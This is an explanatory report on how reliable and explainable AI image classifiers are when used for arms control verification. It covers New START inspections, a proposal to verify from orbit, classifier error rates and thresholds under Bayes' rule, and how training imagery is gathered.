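# Reliability and Explainability Limits of AI in Arms Control Verification

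## How treaties are verified and where AI classifiers come in

Arms control verification means judging whether a state is complying with an arms control treaty it has joined. Governments have long relied on satellites and other remote sensors, declarations exchanged by the parties, and on-site inspectors. Researchers and some governments now want to add artificial intelligence, mostly classifiers, which are computer models that assign an input, such as a satellite image, to a category, such as "launcher" or "no launcher". A classifier can process far more imagery than a team of analysts, but it makes mistakes, two versions built in the same way can disagree, and its developers usually cannot explain why it classified a particular image as it did. How much these faults matter depends on the classifier's role within a treaty. Treaties that would restrict AI itself pose a separate problem. *Nuclear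 Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines the record of nuclear agreements for guidance on it.

### Monitoring, verification and the compliance finding

Monitoring, verification and compliance findings are distinct, though ordinary speech blurs them. Monitoring means collecting information about what a treaty party is doing. Verification means judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether that party complies with its treaty. A compliance finding is a formal judgement by a state or treaty body that a party has or has not kept its obligations. Suppose a satellite photographs eleven bombers at a base where the owner declared ten. Taking the photograph is monitoring. Working out whether the eleventh aircraft is a visitor, a dummy or a bomber missing from the declaration is verification. A finding follows only if a government decides to accuse the other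 side formally, and governments weigh more than the evidence in that decision.

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, shows the whole verification sequence. The two countries signed it in April 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads. *Inspections Without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a report from the Federation of American Scientists and a Princeton University research programme, describes the verification measures that accompanied these limits.

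The parties first gave each other the coordinates of their missile, submarine and bomber bases, with site diagrams and the type, number and location of their weapons. They exchanged data twice a year. Between exchanges, they notified each other of events such as a launcher gaining or losing its missile, a new vehicle leaving the factory, or a bomber spending more than 24 hours at a base outside the declared list. Accountable missiles, launchers and bombers carried unique identifier tags. A specific false declaration is easier to catch than no declaration, because the other side knows which base to check and what number to expect there.

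Inspectors then made spot checks. Each side could make up to 18 visits a year, ten to operating missile, submarine and air bases and eight to places such as storage, repair and test sites. To check warheads, the inspectors picked a missile, the host exposed its front section under a cover, and the inspectors compared the number of bumps in the cover with the declared number of warheads. If the host said an object under the cover was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with radiation detectors. One gap in the procedure was that the host had an hour after an inspection was announced to lock down the base, which was often enough time for Russia to drive its mobile launchers out. Inspections rarely uncovered violations directly, according to Morić and Korda, who regard a party's refusal to cooperate or clarify as a better warning sign.

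Both sides also monitored each other with national technical means, a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. Article X of the treaty forbade interference with them. The treaty left the term undefined, which protected each side's sources and concealed what its sensors could do. A government that cannot show its best pictures, however, has trouble persuading a treaty partner, or anyone else, that it has caught a violation. Releasing such pictures can reveal a satellite's capabilities. In August 2019 President Trump tweeted a classified satellite picture of a failed Iranian missile launch. Amateur analysts traced it to an American KH-11 reconnaissance satellite, and the picture revealed that such satellites resolve details of about 10 centimetres, roughly three times finer than most high-resolution commercial imagery.

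The parties could take suspected problems to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body for technical questions and disputes. Russian inspectors, for example, objected to the hard covers that the United States placed over the warheads of its Trident II submarine missiles, because they worried that a missile might carry more than eight warheads. A complaint like that is easy to discuss because both sides can look at the same missile and cover.

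New START had no court above the parties, so each government made its own findings, which could be more complicated than a simple verdict of cheating. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In June 2023 the State Department announced countermeasures to what it called Russia's violations, and the United States withheld data exchanges, notifications, inspections and missile telemetry. Yet in January 2025 the department assessed with high confidence that Russia had undertaken no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Russia was breaking its transparency obligations but, as far as Washington could tell, staying roughly within those limits.

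New START expired on 5 February 2026, according to Global Security Review, a commentary site. The treaty allowed no further extension, although President Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its limits for another year. Its expiry ended the legal limits, the duty to declare and notify, the right to inspect and the treaty's own ban on interfering with satellites. The satellites still fly, and a narrower practice of notification continues under a separate 1988 agreement, through which the United States and Russia were still announcing ballistic missile launches to each other in November 2025.

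### A proposal to verify from orbit

Three months before New START expired, Morić and Korda proposed an interim agreement that starts from Russia's refusal to admit inspectors. It would keep the treaty's limits, resume data exchanges and notifications, renew the promise not to interfere with satellites, and replace inspection visits with "cooperative technical means", which is remote monitoring that the monitored state actively helps. National technical means require that state only to refrain from hiding things, while the proposal would also require it to show them.

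The inspecting party would choose a missile silo and a time window, and the host would open the silo door while a satellite passed over. To let the other side count warheads, the host would remove a missile's nose cover so that the re-entry vehicles, the cones that hold the warheads, were visible from above. Mobile launchers and bombers would carry painted codes large enough to read from space. The agreement need not be a binding treaty. Morić and Korda cite the precedent of SALT II, the 1979 arms limitation treaty, which the US Senate never ratified. Both sides observed it until 1986 and checked on each other mainly with satellites and other intelligence.

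How well satellite monitoring would work depends on what is being monitored. Silo construction is hard to hide. Digging one American Minuteman silo threw up around 1,100 cubic metres of earth, and in 2021 non-governmental analysts found hundreds of new silos in northern China within two months. Missile loading requires frequent images. A Sandia National Laboratories study from 2000 found that loading a Russian SS-18 takes about 12 hours, so the monitoring side needs a picture more often than that. The contents of a launcher are harder to determine. One commercial image with 30-centimetre resolution shows five bumps in a submarine's open tubes, but Morić and Korda cannot tell whether they are loaded missile canisters or protective water seals. No satellite can establish whether a re-entry vehicle contains a warhead or a decoy, so a count from orbit gives an upper limit on the number of warheads.

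Morić and Korda are not entirely consistent about how much confidence these measures would provide. In one place they say the measures could give the same mutual transparency as New START. Elsewhere they say detection would at first be less likely than with inspectors and might approach the older standard over time, which is easier to defend. They also read the American assessment of January 2025 as a sign that remote monitoring can catch significant violations for at least two years after the last inspection. This reads a lot into the assessment, because analysts who report that nothing large happened have not shown that they would have noticed if it had. Those analysts also still had years of declarations and inspections to compare against, along with other kinds of secret intelligence. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) had made a more cautious case, in which remote monitoring complements inspections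 and may make verification more robust and less intrusive. Replacing inspections with remote monitoring requires more from the sensors and from whatever interprets their images.

### The job the proposal gives to AI

Morić and Korda bring in AI most directly for bombers. New START counted every operational heavy bomber as one deployed launcher carrying one warhead, whatever it actually carried, so a correct count of bombers gives both their launcher and warhead totals under the treaty. Bombers are also large metal objects parked on open airfields in a modest number of places.

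The first sensor is a synthetic aperture radar satellite, which sends out microwave pulses and records what comes back, so it can make images at night and through cloud. An algorithm would search each radar image of an air base, detect the aircraft, classify them by type and count the nuclear bombers. Once the weather cleared, the system would cue a sharper optical satellite that could read the codes on the aircraft. Remote inspectors would compare those codes with the declared list to check whether each bomber was where it should be and whether any had been outside national territory longer than the agreement allowed. As an illustration, the report shows an algorithm's detection and classification of airplanes and helicopters in 2020 radar images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base in Ryazan oblast.

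Classifying an aircraft requires sharper imagery than detecting it. According to a table that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published in 1996, reprinted by Morić and Korda, analysts need a resolution of 4.5 metres to detect an aircraft, 1.5 metres to identify its general type, 1 metre to identify it precisely, and 15 centimetres to describe its dimensions and equipment. Some distinctions that matter to a treaty require resolution at the finer end of this range. A nuclear-capable B-52 differs outwardly from a conventional one by a fin on each side of the fuselage, about 30 centimetres long, which is one pixel in the best ordinary commercial imagery.

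The two-stage design is also better at catching the algorithm's false alarms than its misses. If the algorithm mistakes a transport plane for a bomber, the sharper image should expose the mistake, though taking it uses some satellite time. A missed bomber, however, would not trigger a sharper image. A cheating state would most want the system to overlook an undeclared bomber, which would carry no code and appear on no list. The radar count may be the only check on that aircraft unless somebody happens to look at the base for another reason.

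Morić and Korda also propose a smaller task for algorithms at warhead storage sites. Successive radar passes over the same ground can reveal disturbances too slight for an ordinary photograph, such as vehicle tracks, and software would alert inspectors to anomalous activity. The host could help by covering access roads with compacted sand or laying metal chains across them, so that passing trucks left a mark. The algorithm would have to identify unusual activity rather than produce a count, so it would need a record of normal activity at that site.

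### What treaty bodies do today

None of this is a working treaty arrangement. The closest example in operation is at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency uses satellite images to assess whether states' declarations are correct and complete and to prepare inspectors for visits. Morić and Korda report that it also uses series of radar images to detect undisclosed activity at nuclear sites between observations. This is signal processing and need not involve a trained classifier. The US Department of Energy has funded research that trains and validates machine-learning algorithms on satellite images for this kind of work. The research shows interest in such a tool, but it does not establish whether the agency's inspectors rely on one.

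Other treaty bodies work mostly with different evidence. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which watches for nuclear explosions, runs stations that record seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound in air and radioactive particles. Its computers assemble a first list of events and human analysts correct it, but the member states judge whether an event was a nuclear test. This is a useful model for any classifier because the machine's output is used only for monitoring. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons works chiefly from declarations, inspections and laboratory samples, so a classifier that finds bombers in radar images would be of little use there. In September 2025, President Trump proposed an AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

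The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt wrote in 2022 that drones and other uncrewed vehicles were already beginning to improve verification. It described making AI useful for arms control as the most promising application, but a significantly more difficult one.

### How a classifier works

A computer stores a satellite image as a grid of numbers, which record brightness in an optical image and the strength of the returning pulse in a radar image. An image of an air base is too big to process in one piece, so developers cut it into small square tiles and give them to the model one at a time. The model is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable constants, called parameters, that often number in the millions. For each tile, it produces a score, say between 0 and 1, for the category "bomber". The operators choose a threshold, and the system flags every tile that scores above it.

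Training software sets the model's parameters using example tiles. Developers collect the tiles, and a person or a rule labels each one with the category it is supposed to belong to. The model starts with random parameters, so its first scores are worthless. The software compares those scores with the labels and computes a single number, the error, that measures how wrong they are. It then works out whether increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the error, and changes each one slightly in the direction that does. It repeats this on batch after batch of tiles until the error stops falling. One complete fitting is called a training run. When the developers stop changing the parameters, they have a fixed model that they can use.

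A model can do well on its training tiles by learning quirks that will not recur, such as the pattern of the tarmac at one base. Developers therefore hold back some labelled tiles and test the model on those. In an invented test of 1,000 tiles, 100 contain a bomber. If the model flags 90 of the 100, its detection rate, the share of real targets that it flags, is 90%. If it also flags 18 of the 900 tiles without a bomber, its false alarm rate is 2%. Operators can trade one rate against the other by moving the threshold. A lower threshold might catch 96 of the bombers but also flag 60 tiles without one. The mathematics does not determine which setting a government should prefer.

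The test result holds for tiles like those in the test, where one in ten contained a bomber. On a real airfield, nearly all tiles would show grass, concrete or some other aircraft. Counting adds another complication, because a plane that straddles the border between two tiles can produce two flags or none. Developers usually overlap the tiles, or use a model that draws a box around each object, and then merge duplicates. Each of these choices affects the count that inspectors receive.

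Chance affects each of these stages. The images developers have depend on which bases they know about and on which days satellites passed over. They may have very few images of rare weapons, and some researchers generate synthetic ones, as Hoster, Al-Sayed, Biessmann and colleagues (2024) did in *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery*. Two analysts can label the same blurred shape differently. In training, a random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, determines the starting parameters and the order of the tiles, so a second run with another seed produces a different model. The two models may get the same test score and still classify a particular aircraft differently. Even with a fixed model, the classification of a tile that scores close to the threshold can change if the next image is taken from a slightly different angle.

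According to her Union of Concerned Scientists profile, Sara Al-Sayed, a co-author of the synthetic-imagery paper, studies how machine learning with satellite data affects the verification of arms control agreements, and how bias in training data might distort the reading of evidence about strategic weapons. Her 2026 article on the subject, in the German journal *Zeitschrift für Friedens- und Konfliktforschung*, has "trustworthy arms control verification" in its title.

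The model's answer is harder to trust because it comes without stated reasons. Its developers can inspect every parameter and repeat every calculation without finding a reason such as "the wings are swept and there are four engines". A New START inspector who counted four bumps where the host had declared three could point to the fourth, and the host could look at it and explain. If the United States sent Russia a radar tile, the model and its score of 0.93, Russian engineers could run the model on the tile and confirm the score. This would show them that the Americans had reported the output honestly, but it would give them no further evidence about whether the aircraft was a bomber.

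## Setting the error rates a treaty can tolerate

The government that will use a classifier to verify a treaty first has to work out what the treaty forbids, how large a breach must be to matter and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Those answers determine how often the classifier may be wrong. Developers often work in the opposite order, starting with the images they happen to have and reporting whatever error rates their classifier achieves on them.

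### Defining the task

Suppose a treaty limits road-mobile launchers, the trucks that carry and fire ballistic missiles. A satellite image could help answer at least four questions about them, and the same mistake has different consequences for each.

One question is presence, meaning whether a tile contains a launcher at all. It suits ground where the other party has declared no launchers, since any launcher there is a problem. Identifying the type of vehicle is harder, because the classifier has to separate the launchers that the treaty limits from cranes, fuel trucks and launchers for shorter-range missiles. Morić and Korda show a commercial image of mobile launchers at a complex in Pakistan and point to their dimensions, number of axles and alignment as the distinguishing features.

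A count combines many individual classifications, so their errors can add up or cancel out. A classifier that finds 95% of launchers and makes no false alarms will count about 190 when 200 are present, which could hide an excess of ten over a limit of 190. If a classifier misses one launcher and mistakes a crane for another, the total is still correct, so it doesn't reveal either error.

The last question is whether anything has changed, and here a consistent mistake may do no harm. A classifier that labels the same crane a launcher on Monday and on Friday still correctly shows no change. The danger is a slow build-up, which a detector tuned to sudden jumps in the number of launchers would miss. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) makes a similar distinction for nuclear material, between abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a bomb's worth at once, and protracted diversion, in which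 it takes small amounts that add up over time.

The worked example from here on is a presence task. Each day a classifier screens 10,000 tiles of ground where the other party has declared no launchers, and two of those tiles each contain one undeclared launcher.

### How large a violation matters

Nobody can verify a treaty with certainty, as SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted in the preface to a Cold War study of verification. SIPRI then asked what scale of evasion would be militarily significant. The American standard, "effective verification", builds on that question. In congressional testimony, *The New START Treaty*, a State Department official described it as the ability to detect that Russia was preparing to exceed the limits, or was cheating significantly, well before this threatened American security. The official also expected the treaty's measures to reveal smaller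 inconsistencies that could grow into a threat if unnoticed. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) gives nearly the same definition.

The standard therefore includes a size and a deadline but sets no number for either. Some breaches are clearly too small to count. Ifft's paper on arms control verification distinguishes technical violations, such as late reports and mistakes by commanders who do not know an agreement's details, from a "material breach" that affects the treaty's purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have exceeded the limit on deployed warheads by a small number during parts of 2024. Few planners would think a handful of warheads above 1,550 changed the military balance. A monitoring system that could reliably catch such an excess would cost far more than the excess was worth to Russia.

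Critics of this doctrine object that governments use "not significant" as an excuse. The Heritage Foundation's Soviet-era paper *The Verification Issue* held that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, citing the development of the SS-25 missile. DeSutter (2010), a former assistant secretary of state for verification, argued in *Verification and the New START Treaty* that New START was much less verifiable than the original START treaty of 1991, and that cheating is more dangerous to a country without strong missile defences. If the point about missile defences is right, the smallest violation that matters depends on the victim's forces as well as the cheater's, and two governments reading the same treaty can reasonably arrive at different thresholds.

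Negotiators can also start from what their sensors can check and write limits to match. A former Senate intelligence committee staff member, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy (2020), judged that the central limits of START and the 1987 INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles were well matched to American verification capabilities. Mobile launchers are harder to limit this way. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* criticized the 2010 treaty for dropping START's continuous monitoring of mobile missile production. Without a count of launchers leaving the factory, satellites have to find more of them in the field.

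### What each mistake costs

A missed violation gives the cheater whatever military advantage the extra launchers bring and deprives the other side of time to respond. Weak monitoring also does harm when no one is cheating, because a government that knows its monitoring misses a lot will tend to assume the worst about what it cannot see. The Arms Control Association warned that weak verification raises each side's estimates of the other's forces. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon 2026) makes a similar point, that governments facing very dangerous technologies find it difficult to stop thinking about worst cases. Baker adds that weak monitoring gives each party a reason to cheat in case the other already is.

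The harm a false alarm does depends on how far the response to it goes. An analyst can dismiss one in a few minutes. A second look with a sharper satellite uses capacity that could have gone elsewhere. If the government questions its treaty partner, the partner has to explain an activity that may be innocent but secret. A wrong public accusation makes the accuser less credible the next time, and governments have accused each other wrongly before. Monitoring equipment can also create this kind of problem. *The Benefits and Challenges of Active Monitoring* (Brotz, Fernandez and DeLand, 2013) studied electronic tags for warheads and warned that any unexpected behaviour by the system would probably raise the partner's suspicion and require an explanation.

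Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, explained in Senate testimony that under a treaty in force the United States can demand explanations of suspected violations and the other party has to respond. Russia had the same right. Since New START expired, neither country has had to answer under it, so the same false alarm is now harder to clear up. Morić and Korda propose an interim agreement that would create a new body to resolve such disputes.

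### How the IAEA turns goals into probabilities

The IAEA has gone further than most arms control bodies in setting numerical standards. It accepts that absolute assurance is impossible and starts from a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA bases its deadlines for detecting a diversion on estimates of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components: seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

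The third ingredient is a probability of detection. The agency commonly uses three levels, 20%, 50% and 90%, which it calls low, medium and high. Inspectors cannot measure every container in a store, so they calculate how many to pick at random from

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

where N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and D is the number of containers that a state would have to falsify to obtain a significant quantity. Take 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A diverter needs 8 kilograms and so has to empty four, which makes D equal to 4. A 90% chance of picking at least one empty container requires 44 checks, while 50% requires 16 and 20% only 6.

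These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an empty container once they have picked it. If their instrument identified one only 80% of the time, the 44 checks would give a detection probability of about 83%. The IAEA explicitly separates the chance of selecting a falsified item from the chance of identifying it as false. Detection depends on both, but the level that inspectors choose covers only selection. Satellite monitoring also requires both steps, because a satellite must photograph the launcher and the classifier must then flag it.

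The same formula applies to launchers. Suppose a government decides that 20 hidden launchers would be militarily significant and wants a 90% chance of finding at least one before the deadline. If the chances of finding different launchers are independent, the sensors and classifier need only about an 11% chance of finding each one, because 0.89^20 is about 0.1. A government that shares the Heritage Foundation's suspicion of small violations might set the number at two, which would raise the required chance to 68% per launcher. The disagreement over what counts as significant therefore changes the required chance about sixfold.

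Borrowing from the IAEA has limits. Its inspectors sample from a list of declared items, so they can give every item the same chance of selection. Hidden launchers are on no list, and a cheating state decides where to put them. Panda also distinguishes the IAEA's work inside states from arms control between states. He notes that arms control has no general form of verification and that the parties agree a protocol for each treaty. They would have to negotiate numbers like these from scratch.

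The agency also limits false alarms. Before it runs a statistical test, it sets the probability of a false alarm, generally at a low value such as 1%, so that inspectors do not spend their time on meaningless discrepancies. An agency that runs a hundred tests at that rate can expect one false alarm, which is tolerable. But a classifier that examines 10,000 tiles a day would raise about 100 false alarms a day at the same rate.

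### Why most flags can be false

If the classifier in the launcher example has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, it flags an average of 1.9 of the two tiles with a launcher each day. It also flags about 100 of the 9,998 tiles without one, so fewer than 2% of the flagged tiles contain a launcher.

The general formula is Bayes' rule, which combines the classifier's error rates with the base rate, the share of all examined tiles that contain a target:

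share of flags that are real = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is 2 in 10,000, or 0.0002. The numerator is 0.95 × 0.0002 = 0.00019, and the denominator is 0.00019 + 0.01 × 0.9998, or about 0.0102. Dividing gives 1.9%. The table repeats the calculation for two lower false alarm rates and, for comparison, includes a program that never flags anything.

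| False alarm rate | Real flags a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are real | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9 | 100 | 1.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.9 | 10 | 16% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.9 | 1 | 66% | 99.99% |
| Program that never flags | 0 | 0 | none | 99.98% |

Developers most readily quote overall accuracy, the share of all tiles that the classifier gets right, but it is useless for setting a treaty's error rates. The program that never flags anything is more accurate than two of the three real classifiers, because it correctly labels the 9,998 of 10,000 tiles that are empty. A government has to ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, and supply its own estimate of the base rate.

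The share of flags that are real depends heavily on the base rate. If one tile in ten held a launcher, as in a typical laboratory test, 91% of the flags from the 1% classifier would be real. With the same error rates, the share falls to under 2% at the base rate estimated for the field. Nobody knows the true base rate there, because the number of undeclared launchers is what the monitoring is supposed to find out. If the other party is honest, the base rate is zero and every flag is false.

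The number of flags cannot show whether a party is cheating either. The 1% classifier produces about 100 flags a day with no cheating and about 102 with two launchers present, a difference well within the chance variation of around ten. Even at a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the classifier would produce about 365 false flags a year for a fully compliant party. A flag can therefore only be a reason to look again. The IAEA treats anomalies in seals and surveillance cameras similarly. An anomaly does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, and inspectors resolve it by verifying the material itself.

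A false alarm rate of 0.01% is hard to prove because measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of empty test tiles.

### Repeated looks

Repeated satellite passes should make detection more likely. Suppose a classifier has a 30% chance of flagging a launcher under trees on each pass. The chance of missing it on all ten passes is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one flag is 97%. This holds only if the launcher is always in view and the passes are independent, meaning that a miss today does not make a miss tomorrow more likely. If the launcher spends half its time inside a shelter, the chance per pass falls to 15%, and the chance of at least one flag in ten passes falls to 80%.

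Repeated images may not make a miss much less likely, because the model's errors may not be independent. If it missed the launcher because the light was poor or the truck stood at an odd angle, a later image may reveal it, since those conditions change from day to day. If its training images never included a launcher under that kind of netting, the model will do no better on the tenth image than on the first. The IAEA calls the first kind of error random, meaning that it varies between measurements and shrinks when inspectors average repeated measurements. It calls the second kind systematic, meaning that it stays the same and averaging does not reduce it.

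An average detection rate does not show whether a classifier misses launchers at random or keeps missing the same ones. For example, three hypothetical classifiers might each detect an average of 30% of launchers per pass. The first has a 30% chance of detecting each launcher on each pass, so it finds 97% of them after ten passes. The second has a 60% chance of detecting each launcher in half the group and never detects the rest, so it finds 50%. The third detects the same 30% every time, so it finds only 30%. To know which kind they have, developers must photograph the same launchers many times and check whether the classifier keeps missing the same ones.

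The IAEA estimates the systematic error of its instruments by measuring standards, which are samples whose true value it already knows, and it sometimes corrects its readings accordingly. Some unknown error, which it calls residual bias, may remain. A state could test a classifier in a similar way by hiding its own launchers and photographing them from orbit. The state would learn how the classifier handles launchers hidden by its own methods, though perhaps not by the other side's.

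Nuclear verification has already had a large systematic error. Baker describes how the IAEA's older safeguards, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and how Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. More visits to the declared sites would have made little difference. States later gave the agency wider powers, and Baker knows of no major failure under the strengthened system. A cheating state will look for this kind of blind spot, and if it finds a concealment method that works once, it will use that method for every launcher. The 11% requirement calculated earlier then fails, because the 20 launchers no longer have independent chances of being found.

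Repeated passes also multiply false alarms. If analysts follow up every place that the classifier flags at least once in ten passes, a 1% false alarm rate per pass becomes about 9.6%, or roughly 960 empty places instead of 100. They could instead require flags on two separate passes, which removes most random false alarms but makes an elusive launcher harder to catch. Systematic false alarms are easier to deal with, because analysts soon recognize a crane that the classifier flags every day and can exclude it.

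### Choosing the threshold

In the table of false alarm rates, the detection rate stayed at 95%. Lowering the false alarm rate without lowering the detection rate takes a better model. With a given model, the operators can only move the threshold, which reduces one error but increases the other. Suppose one model performs as follows at three threshold settings (the figures are again invented).

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Launchers missed a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are real |
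|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 0.1 | 100 | 1.9% |
| Middle | 80% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 10 | 14% |
| High | 50% | 0.01% | 1.0 | 1 | 50% |

The best setting depends on how many false flags, R, a government would accept to avoid one missed launcher. The daily harm from errors, measured in false flags, is 0.1R + 100 at the low threshold, 0.4R + 10 at the middle one and R + 1 at the high one. The high threshold does the least harm when R is below about 15, the low one when R is above about 300, and the middle one in between. The IAEA faces the same trade-off in its statistical tests, where the threshold corresponds to the critical region, the range of results that leads inspectors to reject a state's figure.

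Two parties to the same treaty can reasonably hold different values of R. The monitoring state bears most of the harm from a missed launcher, and if it agrees with DeSutter about missile defences it will rate that harm as severe. The monitored state bears much of the burden of false flags, because it has to explain its cranes and perhaps open its sheds, so it will ask for a high threshold. An honest state would ask for this to reduce intrusions and a cheating state to increase misses, so the request is not evidence of its intentions. The conflict would be milder if each side monitored the other in the same way, but Russia fields road-mobile long-range missiles and the United States does not, so a launcher classifier would mostly be used on Russia.

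The monitoring state can use two thresholds, a low one for deciding where to point a higher-resolution satellite and a much higher one for questioning the other government. If it uses its own satellites and model, it can set the first without consulting anyone. The second is worth negotiating in advance. The IAEA's practice of fixing the false alarm probability before a test is a good precedent, because a party that sets its standard after seeing the result can choose one that gives the answer it wants.

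## Collecting images to train and test the classifier

Developers need images to train and test the classifier that screens 10,000 tiles a day for undeclared launchers. Images of empty ground are easy to get, but images of launchers are hard to get because launchers are few and their owners hide them. The monitoring state may never have photographed the type that worries it most.

### Why images of weapons are scarce

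Images already known to contain a launcher are scarce, even though satellites produce far more imagery than anyone can look at. Maxar, a major commercial operator, collects about 80 terabytes a day on average, according to Hoster and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), a seminar announcement, estimates that commercial high-resolution satellites photograph millions of square kilometres a day and that one analyst can review only about 100.

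For ordinary objects, researchers can make up for weak examples by collecting more of them. In August 2017 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, released Functional Map of the World, a set of one million satellite images labeled in 62 classes such as airstrips, shipyards and surface mines. *Satellite Image Classification with Deep Learning* (2020) describes a system trained on these images that classified about 83% of images correctly but reached 95% in only 15 classes.

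Developers cannot assemble a large, varied set of images of missile launchers, because a state may own only a few dozen of a given type. A satellite can photograph the same launcher on a hundred different days, but all the images will show one truck at one base.

The appearance of weapons also differs from country to country. In *Eyes in the Sky*, Korda (2026) describes how analysts found China's new missile silos in 2021. His colleague Hans Kristensen noticed a military exercise in a Chinese state television video and traced it to a training area of 1,000 square kilometres, where China was building silos under inflatable domes that kept out the desert weather and hid the work from satellites. The domes were so distinctive that within a month Korda and others had used them to find three more fields, with room for 320 silos. A classifier trained on those images would learn to recognise the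 domes. It might be very good at finding the next Chinese silo field under construction but fail to detect a Russian silo, or a Chinese one without its dome.

Air defence sites also vary in appearance. Scale AI's *SAM Introduction*, which describes the company's own detector, explains that the SA-2 and SA-3, two older surface-to-air missile systems common in former Soviet satellite states, usually appear as a hexagonal pattern in the ground with launchers around it and a radar near the centre. A newer mobile system parked in a field has no hexagon. Stanford HAI doubts that weapons factories share a pattern a classifier could learn, because the signs are subtle, owners disguise them, and they vary from one facility to the next.

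### Who can supply the images

Governments with reconnaissance satellites have the best images but usually keep them secret. Satellite companies also have large archives and now train models on them. Chang Guang, the Chinese company that operates the Jilin-1 satellites, used its own imagery to train a model that identifies aircraft, warships and military installations, according to Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit*. The company has said its system helps compile a global database of important military targets. In May 2026 the US State Department sanctioned Chang Guang, accusing it of supplying imagery that enabled Iranian strikes on American forces. One treaty party may therefore refuse to deal with a company that has a useful archive.

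Sharing the training images also carries a risk. *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (2024) examines Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin that labels important components of American and allied destroyers. It shows that outsiders can train a comparable model on such a dataset and study the model's abilities. If a government gave its launcher images to a treaty partner for the sake of openness, the partner could do the same and look for launchers that its model misses.

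Researchers outside government have far fewer images to work with. A forensic imagery analyst who collected published satellite pictures for a research archive describes their options in E-International Relations' *What I Learned from Geolocating 1,000 Satellite Images*. Google Earth Pro offers images at resolutions of 30 and 50 centimetres but may not update an area for months or years. The Sentinel and Landsat satellites photograph the same area every five to eight days and their images are free, but the resolutions are 10 and 30 metres. A 20-metre launcher truck would be two pixels long in a Sentinel image and less than one in a Landsat image. News outlets, governments and campaign groups publish sharper pictures, but the analyst estimates a dozen a week at best, and they show newsworthy subjects such as a bombed refinery or a military build-up. If a launcher classifier were trained on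 these pictures, most of the launchers in its training data would be ones that somebody had already found.

The treaty partner could supply the best examples, because it knows where its launchers are. It could park them in the open at agreed times while the other side's satellites passed over, much as Morić and Korda propose that a host open its silos. The labels would be correct, and the monitoring state would take the pictures itself. But the partner would choose which launchers to show, how they were painted and where they were parked. If it showed only clean launchers on bare concrete, the classifier could learn to rely on those conditions and miss a muddy launcher under trees, even though every training image was genuine. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes cruder ways to corrupt an opponent's training data, such as planting synthetic images and forged documents.

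The monitoring state can guard against an unrepresentative display by choosing which launcher is shown and when, as inspectors chose a missile under New START. It should also test the classifier on launchers that its own satellites found without the host's help. If the classifier does much worse on those than on the displayed launchers, the display was unrepresentative, whether or not the host intended it to be.

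### How each choice changes the model

If the developers know of ten garrisons where the other country keeps its launchers, images of those garrisons will give them the most training examples, but every launcher will appear near fences, sheds and paved yards. The model may learn to rely on those surroundings, which is a serious fault when its task is to search ground where no one has declared a launcher. Training instead on launchers photographed on roads and in forest clearings would give the developers far fewer examples, and the model would probably be worse at finding launchers in garrisons and better at finding them in the field.

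The choice of countries works similarly, and it is reasonable either to use only Russian launchers or to add Chinese and North Korean ones. A model trained only on Russian launchers can learn their particular length and number of axles. Adding the others gives it more examples and more variety, which may help it recognise a new Russian type but may also make it more likely to flag any long truck.

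Developers also face a trade-off between resolution and coverage. Korda writes that several companies now sell images with a resolution of 25 centimetres or better, while others can photograph the whole globe daily at 50 centimetres. A truck 20 metres long and 3 metres wide covers 960 pixels in the sharper image and 240 in the other. A model trained on the sharper images will depend on their detail, but a government that wants daily coverage may have to run it on the coarser ones. Developers can blur the training images to match, but the model will be less capable. Some sensors have hardly any archive. Stanford HAI dates the first commercial high-resolution thermal satellite to the summer of 2023, so developers do not have a decade of its images to train on.

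Dates matter because the sun and the seasons change an image more than a launcher does. Trajectory's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications* shows a pair of Landsat images processed with commercial change-detection software. The software worked as designed, but it detected only differences in the darkness of shadows, which were not what the analyst wanted to know about. A classifier can go wrong in a similar way if the launcher images come mostly from summer, when skies are clear, and the empty images come from all year round. It can then score well by treating green trees as a sign of launchers. Developers can prevent this by pairing each launcher image with an empty one from similar ground, taken in the same month with the sun at a similar height. Functional Map of the World includes the date, sun angle and viewing angle of each image, so developers can match images this way.

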